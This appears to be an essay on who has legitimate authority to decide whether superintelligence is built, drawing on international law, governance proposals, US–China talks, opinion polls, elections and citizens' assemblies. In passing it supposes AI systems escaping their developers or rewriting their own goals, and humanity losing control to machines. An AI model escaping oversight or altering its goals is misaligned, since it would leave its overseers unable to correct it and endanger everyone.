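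Future people have a stronger claim against catastrophes that humanity survives. If developers lose control to machines, or help a dictator take power permanently, people born in 2130 will live in that world and won't be able to vote to change it. The philosopher Derek Parfit's work complicates this claim, because a change that large would affect who meets whom and which children they have. The people of 2130 would therefore owe their existence to the change and couldn't say that a different decision would have been better for them. Most people would still think it wrong to leave them such a world.

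Some countries have tried to give future people a representative. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could examine bills and, in practice, delay them by asking for time to comment. Parliament didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. Wales created a similar commissioner by law in 2015, who can advise and criticise public bodies but not stop them, and that post still exists. People alive today can always dismiss someone who represents people without votes, and they are more likely to do so if he gets in their way.

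Any such representative also has to guess what future people would want. One might say they would want diseases cured sooner, and another that they would gladly wait. A representative with the power to delay AI would have to guess less than one with the power to approve or forbid it, because future people lose little from a short delay.

### The argument from international law

Three law professors in Hong Kong think that states already have a legal duty to protect people from this risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue as follows:

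1. There is some chance that AI will cause human extinction, though scientists don't agree how large it is.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states should not postpone action against grave and irreversible harm just because the science is uncertain.
3. That principle is part of general international law, and it now covers any threat to humanity's existence.
4. The right to life requires states to take active steps to protect people's lives.
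5. So states must regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

If they are right, the duty exists without a new treaty, and a government that lets companies do as they like is breaking the law.

The third step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues accept that the principle's exact legal limits "remain debated". Its best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns environmental damage. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to say whether the principle had become general law, and in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend in that direction. The argument works only if courts accept the principle as binding and then extend it from the environment to software.

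The fourth step has better support, but there is a gap in the baker's case. The main treaty on the right to life is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it but maintains that it owes the treaty's duties only to people on American territory. The UN committee that monitors the treaty disagrees and says a state must also respect the lives of people abroad whom its actions foreseeably endanger.

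Even if every step holds, a country could meet a duty to regulate AI without stopping its development. An American lawyer could cite California's reporting rules as evidence that the country is regulating. No court could easily force the United States to do more, because the International Court of Justice can settle disputes only between states that have accepted its authority.

The argument could still be useful to small countries. Vanuatu, which has about 300,000 people, led a campaign that persuaded the UN General Assembly to ask the court about climate change. In July 2025 the court advised that states have a legal duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. Its advice isn't binding, but Nigeria could seek a similar opinion on AI even if the United States and China both objected, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly.

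### Four designs for an international decision

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, asks which institutions could govern frontier AI. His approach relies on the chips that companies need to train it. Each kind of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, but many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies. Governments can therefore control who gets the chips more easily than who gets nuclear equipment.

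He starts with national rules. A company would first have to notify its government of a large training run, then show that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually get permission. To catch secret training, an inspector could send coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run might answer late. The inspector would learn that the chip was in use, but not what it was calculating.

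An International AI Agency would then check that each country's rules were good enough. Its model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and also helps countries to use nuclear power. Belfield would have the AI agency share the technology's benefits too, so that countries have a reason to join. A treaty would support the agency, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) supports the IAEA, by barring countries without approved rules from importing advanced chips.

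His last proposal is a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies to train frontier models together. A more ambitious alternative is a joint project open to every country, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. MAGIC, a 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, would make one such project the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI.

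| Design | Who has a voice | Who can block a decision | What happens to a state that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | Governments that join | If it copies the IAEA, a majority of its board can report a breach, but any permanent member of the Security Council can veto punishment | Bad publicity, and perhaps sanctions |
| Treaty on chips | Governments that join | In practice, the countries that make the chips | It can't import advanced chips |
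| Allied partnership | The United States, its allies and their companies | Probably the United States, as leader | It stays outside, and may build a rival |
| Joint international project | Governments that join | Depends on its charter; at CERN, each member state has one vote | Under MAGIC, it may not build the most advanced AI |

The treaty's threat to withhold chips would most tightly bind the countries least likely to build superintelligence. It would work well on Nigeria, which makes no advanced chips, and badly on the United States, whose companies design most of them. American firms would lose their supply only if Taiwan, which manufactures most of those chips, also withheld them. The threat may not work for long on China either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to develop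 its own, although he thought it was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Belfield thinks an allied partnership could be more legitimate than a project run by one company or one country. It would represent more people, but the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have only about 13% of the world's population. He treats agreements with adversaries as a later phase, by which time the partners might already have made the most important decision.

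He also concedes that his designs would be much less attractive if better algorithms let people train dangerous models with fewer chips, or if people could spread the training across many small sites. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, which would be too slow if Amodei's timeline is right.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments have tried to set up a world authority over a dangerous technology before. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards, and would inspect every country. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up in stages once the authority was working. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto punishment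 for a country that broke the rules.

The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It also feared that a Western majority on the authority would use inspections to spy on Soviet industry and interfere with it. On 31 December, ten members of the commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

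Stalin might have rejected the plan even on better terms, because he had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945. But the plan gave him an easy reason to refuse, because it required the country that was behind to admit inspectors and stop its research before the country that was ahead gave up anything.

Amodei's wish to slow China down and also deny it chips has a similar weakness, and so does Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead. An agreement in which each side gave up something at every stage would be easier to accept. Any plan to punish violations also has to deal with the UN Security Council veto, which is held by two of the countries most able to build superintelligence.

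The comparison offers some encouragement. A government that fears losing control of a superintelligence has its own reason to hold back, which countries with atomic bombs lacked because they didn't expect the bombs to act against them. Governments also created weaker institutions later. The IAEA opened in 1957 and the NPT took effect in 1970. Nearly every country joined the treaty, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But the treaty took effect 24 years after Baruch's speech, and such slow progress was enough only because the world survived its mistakes in the meantime, including coming close to nuclear war over Cuba.

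### A ban by two great powers

An agreement between the United States and China would be much simpler than a world authority, but the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people. Critics of such a deal object that two countries have no more right to deny everyone a technology without asking than one country has to endanger everyone without asking. If the two agreed to a pause, a patient in Lagos might die for lack of a treatment that AI could have helped develop, without having had any say in the decision.

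The objection fails because declining to build something is different from forbidding others to build it. The United States and China need nobody's permission to stop their own companies, just as Buchak's driver needs nobody's permission to fix the seat belts, even if that makes her late. The patient may be worse off without the cure, which is a reason to keep the pause short, but she had no right to have advanced AI built at everyone else's risk.

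This argument has more force if the United States and China prevent India or Nigeria from building advanced AI, by cutting off chips or threatening an attack. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how this can become unfair. It lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the others promise never to acquire any. The five also promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but more than fifty years later they all still have nuclear weapons. If the United States and China banned superintelligence for everyone else but continued their own research in secret military laboratories, they could end up with permanent power over the rest of the world.

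Two great powers could still defend enforcing limits on other countries, because a superintelligence built in India would endanger Americans and Nigerians too. But Nigerians have the same complaint against the United States, so powers that rely on this argument have to accept the same limits and inspectors themselves.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging model than the NPT. Its members penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade in those chemicals with them. But rich countries had to cut their own use first, and poorer countries got ten extra years and, later, money to help them change. Every country eventually joined. However, the chemicals had affordable substitutes, and superintelligence may have none. A fair ban on superintelligence would at least need to give other countries a vote on when to lift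 the ban and a share of the benefits if somebody eventually builds the technology safely.

China may not want such a deal. The Global Times dismissed Amodei's September essay, and after his November essay several Chinese government advisers and heads of research institutes rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. They were not announcing official policy, though Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes them as leaders. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said "Development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads an AI institute, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

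Their position is closer to Amodei's than it sounds. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Gong wants to require companies to report incidents. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. If he is right, Gao's restrictions would have to apply before anyone knew which systems were dangerous, and that would slow development generally.

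### The US–China dialogue and the United Nations

The United States and China are discussing AI, but not a ban. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the Chinese text uses "AI".

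On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, he said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That would be a valuable limit, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has published a way to check compliance.

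The dialogue has made little visible progress. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led a first round in September and that a second would follow on 27 November. In December, Free Press Journal described the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

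Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could function, each government would also have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. He thought a likely trigger for a report was an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Even if the channel worked, the United States would use it to notify only China of an American accident, and not other countries such as Australia.

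The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue in August 2025, and appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over American objections. The panel and the dialogue can inform governments but can't stop anyone from building AI. Xi has urged the UN to lead on regulating AI, while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported. Xi risks little by taking his position as long as Trump holds his, and he could still use China's veto in the Security Council against any binding measure he disliked.

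### Acting without a world authority

No existing body both represents the whole world and can bind the most powerful countries. The UN General Assembly includes almost every country, but most of its resolutions aren't binding, and it gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto them. Many governments in both bodies don't answer to their own people.

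If nobody has the right to decide for the world, no company has the right to build something that endangers everyone, because building it is itself a decision for the world. Someone who favours private action might conclude instead that nobody has the right to stop a company that wants to build. That reasoning is sound only for companies whose products don't endanger everyone, such as bicycle makers.

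A national government has a better claim to decide than a company does. Voters can remove it, it can bind every developer on its territory, and it can negotiate with other governments. It also already exists, whereas a world authority might take decades to create. These advantages make it well suited to restricting AI, but they don't give it the right to accept a risk of extinction on behalf of the other 96% of humanity.

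Waiting is the most fitting response to the lack of a world authority, because a country that holds back doesn't endanger the baker without asking her. But if every country must wait for a legitimate world body, any government could prolong the wait, perhaps forever, by refusing to cooperate. Meanwhile, people whom advanced AI might have cured would go on dying. A country that waited alone might also leave the decision to a less careful one.

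So the lack of a world body is a reason for individual countries to stop or slow the most dangerous work, and a reason against governments or private developers starting it. There has to be an exception for cases like the asteroid, where holding back would put everyone in greater danger. A government that claimed this exception for superintelligence would have to show outsiders its evidence before it acted. It could, for example, let other countries inspect the work and give them the power to delay it. If it refused even that, other countries would have good reason to doubt that it was acting for their sake.

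## What the public says and how it could decide

No country has voted on whether anyone should build superintelligence, but pollsters have asked people what they think. They did so especially often in the United States in the autumn of 2026, after Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and Amodei had called for a slowdown. The people they polled then had just heard a lot of alarming news about AI.

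The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation linked to the Associated Press, surveyed 2,140 American adults on 24–28 September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

Most people also wanted someone other than the companies to set the rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% against. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the reverse.

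Opinion about AI's overall value was more divided. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% good, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

Public support for caution predates the incidents of 2026. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stricter rules, 72% wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

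### How the wording changes the answer

The polls disagree about how many people want to stop AI, largely because they offered different choices. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, based on a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September. Quinnipiac offered a temporary halt as one of four options, and 30% chose it. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the figures for the two fastest options. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked whether people supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, and just under two-thirds did.

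The AP-NORC poll on the pace of AI development offered the options "too fast", "about right" and "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

| Poll | People asked | Choices | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast; about right; too slow | 64%; 27%; 8% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Stop until safety can be evaluated; slow down; keep the current pace; speed up | 30%; 47%; 14%; 5% |
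| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Slowing down would be good; bad; unsure or no answer | 55%; 13%; about 32% |
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Support an immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds |

In Quinnipiac's poll, someone who would accept either a halt or a slowdown had to pick one, but in the Future of Life Institute's they could support both. Nearly three-quarters of the institute's sample also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have supported both. These figures therefore don't show that support for a pause halved in a year.

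Questions about extinction produce even larger differences. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. ABC News found that 33% saw a high risk of extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in early June thought AI was likely to cause extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 10% could reasonably say that she is concerned, that the risk is high for something so terrible, and that extinction is unlikely. The polls' margins of error are about three percentage points, but they cover only chance differences in who was sampled, not the effect of how the question was asked.

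AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that clear majorities of voters want companies to build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down and keep them under control. This condition is so easy to agree with that we learn little from the result. Amodei could accept it and keep building, because he thinks people will be able to control the systems. The question doesn't cover who would judge whether a system was controllable, or what companies may do while nobody knows.

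The public relations firm Bryson Gillette asked more directly whether companies should build superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters were opposed, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The firm published the result on 30 October, a month after asking the questions. Some of the 58% may object only to companies building it and would accept a government project, so even this question doesn't show how many people want nobody to build it.

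People also want things that may conflict. El Balad reports that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety ahead of leading in innovation, and that 69% said it was important for the United States to keep competing with China.

### Whom people trust to decide

Americans agree much less about who should be in charge. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that 28% of registered voters wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% preferred state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The Future of Life Institute's survey also included scientific bodies as options, and respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked only about federal and state governments, 52% wanted the federal government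 to lead.

Public trust, and so perceived legitimacy, is low for both AI companies and government. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and according to Gallup (2026), only 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, and in the AP-NORC poll 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. So a politician who wants to take the decision away from companies can't assume that people will trust the government with it.

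Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in early 2025, half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. In the median country, 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 27% trusted China. This limited trust matters for any plan in which those two governments decide for everyone else. A University of Melbourne and KPMG study of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted in late 2024 and early 2025, found that 70% thought AI needed regulation. In a January 2025 YouGov poll in Britain for the campaign group ControlAI, about 60% favoured banning AI smarter than humans.

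### Why a poll authorises nobody

Suppose a survey found that 60% of the people in the town below the dam were happy for the company to raise the water. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't give the company the town's permission. The people surveyed gave their own opinions, and their neighbours hadn't chosen them to decide for the town. They may have thought for only ten seconds about a question the pollster chose. For the same reasons, 58% of people opposing companies building superintelligence doesn't amount to a public decision to forbid it.

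Polls can still count against particular claims. Only 19% of Americans want companies to keep the current pace or go faster, so a developer who argues that people would accept the risk if asked has to explain what the others have misunderstood. Polls can also show a government when people are unlikely to accept its decision, which matters if a pause or a licence has to survive several elections.

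### The Statement on Superintelligence

One proposal makes public support a condition for building superintelligence. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement sets no threshold for either condition and doesn't specify who would decide whether they have been met.

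A survey of scientists could measure consensus, though scientists' answers depend on wording too. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. That is clearly not a consensus that AI is safe, but it is harder to say how much agreement would be enough. If 90% of researchers thought a design was safe and the rest thought it would kill everyone, most people would want to hear the minority's reasons before going ahead.

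Somebody would also have to choose the scientists. Those at AI companies know the leading models best but stand to gain if the prohibition ends, while independent scientists have often seen less of the evidence. It would be better to have a panel examine a specific design and publish its findings, including any dissent, than to count opinions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works somewhat like this. Scientists write its reports, and governments approve the summaries line by line, which gives the summaries political weight but also lets governments soften them. The UN's new scientific panel on AI could examine designs this way if companies gave it access to their systems.

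Public buy-in is even harder to measure. If the test were 60% support in a poll, the result could depend on whether the pollster mentioned cures or extinction, and companies could advertise until support reached 60% for a week. A formal vote would be better evidence than a poll because everyone would know beforehand the question and what would follow from the answer. The statement also leaves open whether buy-in from Americans alone would be enough.

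A legislature is the most likely body to declare both conditions met, since it would have to repeal the prohibition anyway. It could require a published scientific finding first and then hold its own vote or call a referendum. The Future of Life Institute couldn't judge this fairly because it campaigns for the prohibition, and neither could a company that wants the prohibition lifted.

Critics can object that conditions this vague might never be met, so a temporary ban could become permanent. Something similar happened in Switzerland. In November 2005, 55.7% of voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. The government paid for a large research programme, which concluded in 2012 that the crops posed no particular danger to health or the environment. Parliament kept extending the ban anyway. The Swiss may have had other good reasons to avoid the crops, but their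 experience shows that scientific agreement doesn't automatically bring public support.

### What the November elections decided

The public usually chooses who decides through elections. The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in which AI was a major issue. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres, which house the computers AI runs on, helped shape important races as Democrats won control of Congress. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

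It is harder to say what those voters wanted Congress to do. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. A vote for Brown because of a noisy data centre nearby doesn't show what the voter thinks about superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar called the results an "early tremor" of an AI earthquake, but winning candidates often claim a mandate for policies they already supported.

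An election also makes voters choose between candidates rather than vote on each issue separately. Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter thought it was likely to cause extinction but left it out of their top two. A voter who wants a ban on superintelligence may still vote for a candidate who opposes one, because the two agree about taxes, abortion and immigration.

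The AI industry also helped pay for the campaigns. NDTV Profit reports that Public First, a group funded partly by Anthropic and Amodei, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules. Ten of the 17 it backed for Congress won. Leading the Future, funded by the investor Marc Andreessen and others, spent at least $54 million in favour of lighter rules, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two more races undecided. Its higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Both groups spent heavily on a Democratic primary in New York in June, and Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, lost it.

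Public First's aims may be good, but its money creates a problem for authorisation. If Congress ever licenses Anthropic to build superintelligence, some of the members voting will owe their seats partly to Anthropic's money. Leading the Future raises the same problem because, according to Miller and colleagues, some of its money comes from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

The new members don't have to pass any AI law. If they pass none, voters can punish them in two years, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

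### A vote in Parliament

A legislature can vote on a specific technology, as Britain's Parliament did with mitochondrial donation, a treatment for women who would otherwise pass on certain severe diseases. Doctors move the mother's genetic material into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The change can pass to later generations, who can't consent to it.

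British law already prohibited the treatment. In 2008 Parliament allowed ministers to propose an exception, subject to another vote. The country's fertility regulator organised scientific reviews and a public consultation. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the treatment by 382 votes to 128, and the House of Lords agreed. Clinics then needed a licence, and the regulator had to approve each patient. In July 2025 doctors announced that eight children had been born after the treatment.

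This is close to the approval process that Lazar and Pascal want for AGI. The treatment stayed illegal until elected representatives had debated it and held a legally binding vote. But it endangered only a few families who had asked for it, and scientists could study it in the laboratory without endangering anyone else. Parliament also took about seven years. AI companies would call a delay that long a ban, though it would be fairly short if they are right that the benefits of AI will last for centuries.

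### Referendums on reactors and data centres

Voters can stop an expensive project even after engineers have finished it. In November 1978, Austria held a binding referendum on whether to switch on a newly built nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, near Vienna. The vote was 50.5% against, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes out of about 3.2 million. The station never opened, and parliament banned nuclear power that December.

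But the vote was also about the chancellor, Bruno Kreisky. He had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. Voters also couldn't ask for a delay or a safer design. A yes-or-no referendum on superintelligence would likewise leave out the options in between, which most Americans seem to prefer.

Americans came closest to a direct vote on AI in November 2026, when towns and counties held ballots on data centres. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio. Some were bans or moratoriums, while others only changed planning rules or required approval for new buildings. The institute thinks local people should make these decisions but opposes a national ban.

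By keeping a data centre out, a town can spare its residents the noise but not the risk from superintelligence, because a company can train the same model elsewhere. Google is expanding its data centres in Malaysia by $15 billion, according to the Cato Institute. A local referendum is therefore a good way to decide where to put a data centre, but not whether to build a system that endangers everyone.

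### Citizens chosen by lottery

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose a small group of people by lottery so that the group resembles the population. The members hear from experts on different sides, discuss the issue for several days and vote on recommendations. Each member has far more influence than a voter in a national election, so learning about the subject is worth the effort.

South Korea used a version of this in 2017. President Moon Jae-in had promised to abandon two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, but he paused construction and let citizens decide. A committee surveyed about 20,000 people and selected 500 of them. After a month of study, 471 took part in the final three-day meeting. In the first survey, about 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to abandon them and the rest were undecided. In the end, 59.5% voted to finish them. A small majority also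 wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power. Voters couldn't have expressed both views in a single yes-or-no referendum. The president wasn't legally bound by the result, but he had promised to respect it, and construction resumed.

Assemblies on AI have had less influence. During its presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI. They gave politicians recommendations that nobody had to adopt. The consultations AI companies run for themselves aren't binding either, and they are less independent.

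An assembly can also be international. Before the 2021 UN climate conference, organisers of the Global Assembly chose 100 people from around the world by lottery, roughly in proportion to where people live. The governments at the conference had no duty to follow the assembly's declaration. The baker in Lagos could be chosen for an assembly like this, but her chance would be about one in 80 million, and she could fairly ask why 100 strangers should have the right to accept a risk for her. An assembly is better suited to advising an elected body, or to writing the question for a referendum, than to making the final decision.

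### Whether voters know enough

The most common argument against asking the public is that most people don't understand AI. The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1957 why voters often know so little. One vote almost never changes a national election, so a person who spends weeks studying an issue gains almost nothing. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that uninformed voting wrongs the people who have to live with the result. If a jury convicted a defendant without listening to the evidence, we would think the defendant had a right to a better jury. A patient who died because voters had banned a technology they knew nothing about would have a similar complaint, and so would everyone if advertisements persuaded voters to approve a superintelligence.

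Brennan's argument is a good reason to inform people before asking them. It is a weaker reason to leave the decision to AI companies, because his jury example also rules out jurors with a financial interest in the verdict.

Experts don't agree about the risk either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute paid specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) to debate long-term risks for several months. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The debate hardly changed either group's mind. Experts know much more than most voters about how the systems work, but that knowledge hasn't been enough to establish how large the danger is.

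Information also changes people's minds in different directions. South Koreans became more favourable to the reactors as they learned about them. In *GM Nation?*, a public debate on genetically modified crops that Britain's government sponsored in 2003, small groups of ordinary people studied the issue for two weeks. They became more aware of possible benefits, for example to poor countries, but also more worried about the risks. So neither developers of superintelligence nor campaigners for a ban can assume that people would agree with them if they knew more.

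Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who then worked at Oxford and Cambridge, question how much of the disagreement is about facts. Their paper *Democratising Risk* (2021) is about the academic study of existential risk as a whole. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who studies existential risk has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how bad each one would be.
2. Those decisions depend on values that reasonable people dispute.
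3. The most influential researchers are a small group whose values are unusual.
4. So their judgements shouldn't settle what risks humanity takes.

The second step is clearest in Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which includes a permanent failure to reach advanced technology. On this definition, a peaceful world that gave up on superintelligence forever could count as a catastrophe comparable to extinction, though many people would think it a good world. Cremer and Kemp trace such views to enthusiasm for technology, utilitarian ethics and a strong concern for the distant future, a combination that most of humanity doesn't share. They want a more diverse field and more democratic decisions about risk.

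Their argument weakens warnings about AI less than it may seem to. Almost everyone thinks it would be terrible if everyone died, whatever they believe about the distant future, and whether an AI system can escape from its developers is a factual question. The public also holds disputed values. Voters may care too little about foreigners or people who don't exist yet, and a healthy majority might outvote the sick.

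Cremer and Kemp's argument is much stronger when it concerns how much risk is acceptable. Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% risk in exchange for knowledge, and Bostrom's simplest model supports taking far larger risks in exchange for longer lives. Aaronson and Bostrom know far more than the baker about computers and probability, but that doesn't tell them how much she values her life, or whether she would trade a 2% chance of her children's deaths for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. She does need experts to tell her honestly how large the risk is.
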